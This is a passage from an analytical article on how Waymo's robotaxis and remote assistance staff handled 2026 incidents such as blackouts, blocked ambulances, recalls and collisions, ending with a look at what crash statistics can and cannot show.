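Two later events tested Waymo's planning, though neither involved a citywide loss of traffic lights. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. More remote agents could not have recharged the cars, so Waymo would have had to keep them away from the crowd or withdraw them while they could still move.

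Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and paused Bay Area service at around 11 am, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two reported cars are a clear improvement on the blackout. However, a substation fire cannot be forecast as a storm can, so it is still unclear how the centre would cope with a sudden surge.

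### When someone has to move the car by hand

Remote agents can only advise a car from a distance, so someone at the scene may have to move it. Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the street and blocked an ambulance. A police officer contacted Waymo and took about 30 seconds to get into the car. He then spent nearly a minute disengaging the automated driving system and driving the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

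Waymo says the Austin episode lasted less than three minutes. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the ambulance found another route and that the head of the local emergency medical service did not believe the delay had affected any patient. DeLatte's (2026) *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* reports that a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion.

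When remote assistance failed in these cases, public employees with other urgent work had to deal with the car. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a car that is in the way with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally ask for permission to drive it themselves. Waymo and city officials agreed at the March hearing that the company relies too much on first responders for this. A company could send its own staff instead, but they would have to reach the car through the same traffic.

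These delays have apparently become routine. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco's emergency department records dozens of robotaxi incidents a month. According to the summary, Missy Cummings estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

### Failures without a request

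A Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue outside a school and run into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. Remote agents were not involved in the moments before the collision, but one in Michigan called 911 afterwards and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

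At 17 mph, a car covers 7.6 metres every second, so an agent could not even have read a question before the impact. The case is therefore not evidence against the agents. Whether the ADS drove faster than a careful driver would have past a line of cars outside a school is a separate question.

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern hazards that left the cars more time. One covers software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update to detect when a car is in such a zone. The need for this update implies that the software sometimes failed to detect the zone, which would make the failure unannounced.

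The other recall shows that detection alone is not enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. Even if the car sends a question as it slows, it could be in the water before anyone replies. A request protects the car only if the ADS also keeps it out of the water until someone answers.

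### When the automatic response does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi's software misread the collision and pulled the car out of traffic, which is often the right response to a minor crash. But the woman was beneath the car, and it dragged her along the road. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

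The ADS has to perceive the scene correctly to choose a safe stop. In this case, the misperception that made a fallback necessary also made the fallback fail. The robotaxi moved without waiting for a remote agent's approval, so even a perfect agent could not have prevented the dragging.

The Santa Monica car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact and moved to the kerb later, on an agent's directions. Stopping first gives a person a chance to check where everyone is before the car moves again. This would not always have been enough, because exterior cameras may not show the ground beneath a car. Waiting also leaves the car blocking the road for longer, but that seems a minor drawback after a collision with a pedestrian.

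A robotaxi can also create danger by stopping in the wrong place. In Austin, a Waymo without passengers stopped inside a railway crossing, just short of the tracks, as a train went by. Waymo called this a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the tracks, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*. Drivers in Texas are supposed to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the tracks. Land Line does not mention remote staff, so it is unclear whether the car had asked for help.

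### Which failures better remote staff could prevent

The cases fall into four types, which call for different remedies:

| Type of failure | Clearest case | What went wrong | Could remote staff have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Austin school bus, January 2026 | The agent misjudged the scene, and the software acted on the answer | Yes, with a correct answer or a second opinion |
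| Late answer | San Francisco blackout | More cars requested help than the agents could handle promptly | Yes, with enough agents on duty |
| No request | Closed construction zones | The software did not recognise where the car was | No, unless they were already watching the car |
| Harmful automatic stop | Cruise crash | The software misread the collision and moved the car | Only if the car had waited for approval |

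Training and staffing address only the first two types of failure. A company that makes its cars request help more often to reduce the third type may cause more of the second. An operator who remotely drives a stuck car could also steer it into something.

These cases do not show how common each type of failure is, because some types are more likely to be noticed than others. Austin's bus cameras film every car that passes an extended stop arm, and a fire crew remembers a robotaxi that gets in its way. But if a remote agent wrongly tells a car that a lane is open and the car turns back a minute later, probably nobody outside the company finds out.

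### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo defends its service by citing its overall safety record. Its California government relations director told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. The company also told The Independent that it has 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, compared with human benchmarks. If these figures are right, the service prevents many injuries, which matters more to most people than a blocked junction.

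But the record measures the cars and the remote staff together, and would barely change if the remote staff got much worse. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 12, one of them caused by a remote error (these numbers are invented, apart from the 88% reduction). If remote errors caused five crashes instead of one, the total would rise to 16 and the reduction would still be 84%, compared with 89% if they caused none.

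Crash counts also omit most of the harm described above. None of the cars that passed Austin's school buses hit anyone, and an ambulance delay does not appear in crash statistics even if it harms the patient. A blackout can also come after years of good service, so a record compiled mostly on ordinary days reveals little about how the service will perform in the next one.

The failures do not prove that remote assistance is unreliable either, because nobody outside Waymo knows what share of questions its agents answer correctly. The wrong answer in Austin could have been one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

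The same gap makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars do better. Austin's human drivers used to commit over 10,000 violations a year, compared with about two dozen by Waymo's cars. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo. Koopman, however, roughly estimates that Waymo does perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. The raw counts are not directly comparable because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group met.

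Investigators could measure how often the agents answer questions about school buses incorrectly. Waymo's logs should contain each prompt and the agent's answer, which could be checked against Austin's bus cameras, an independent record of when the stop arms were out. This would also catch any wrong answers that the ADS did not act on.
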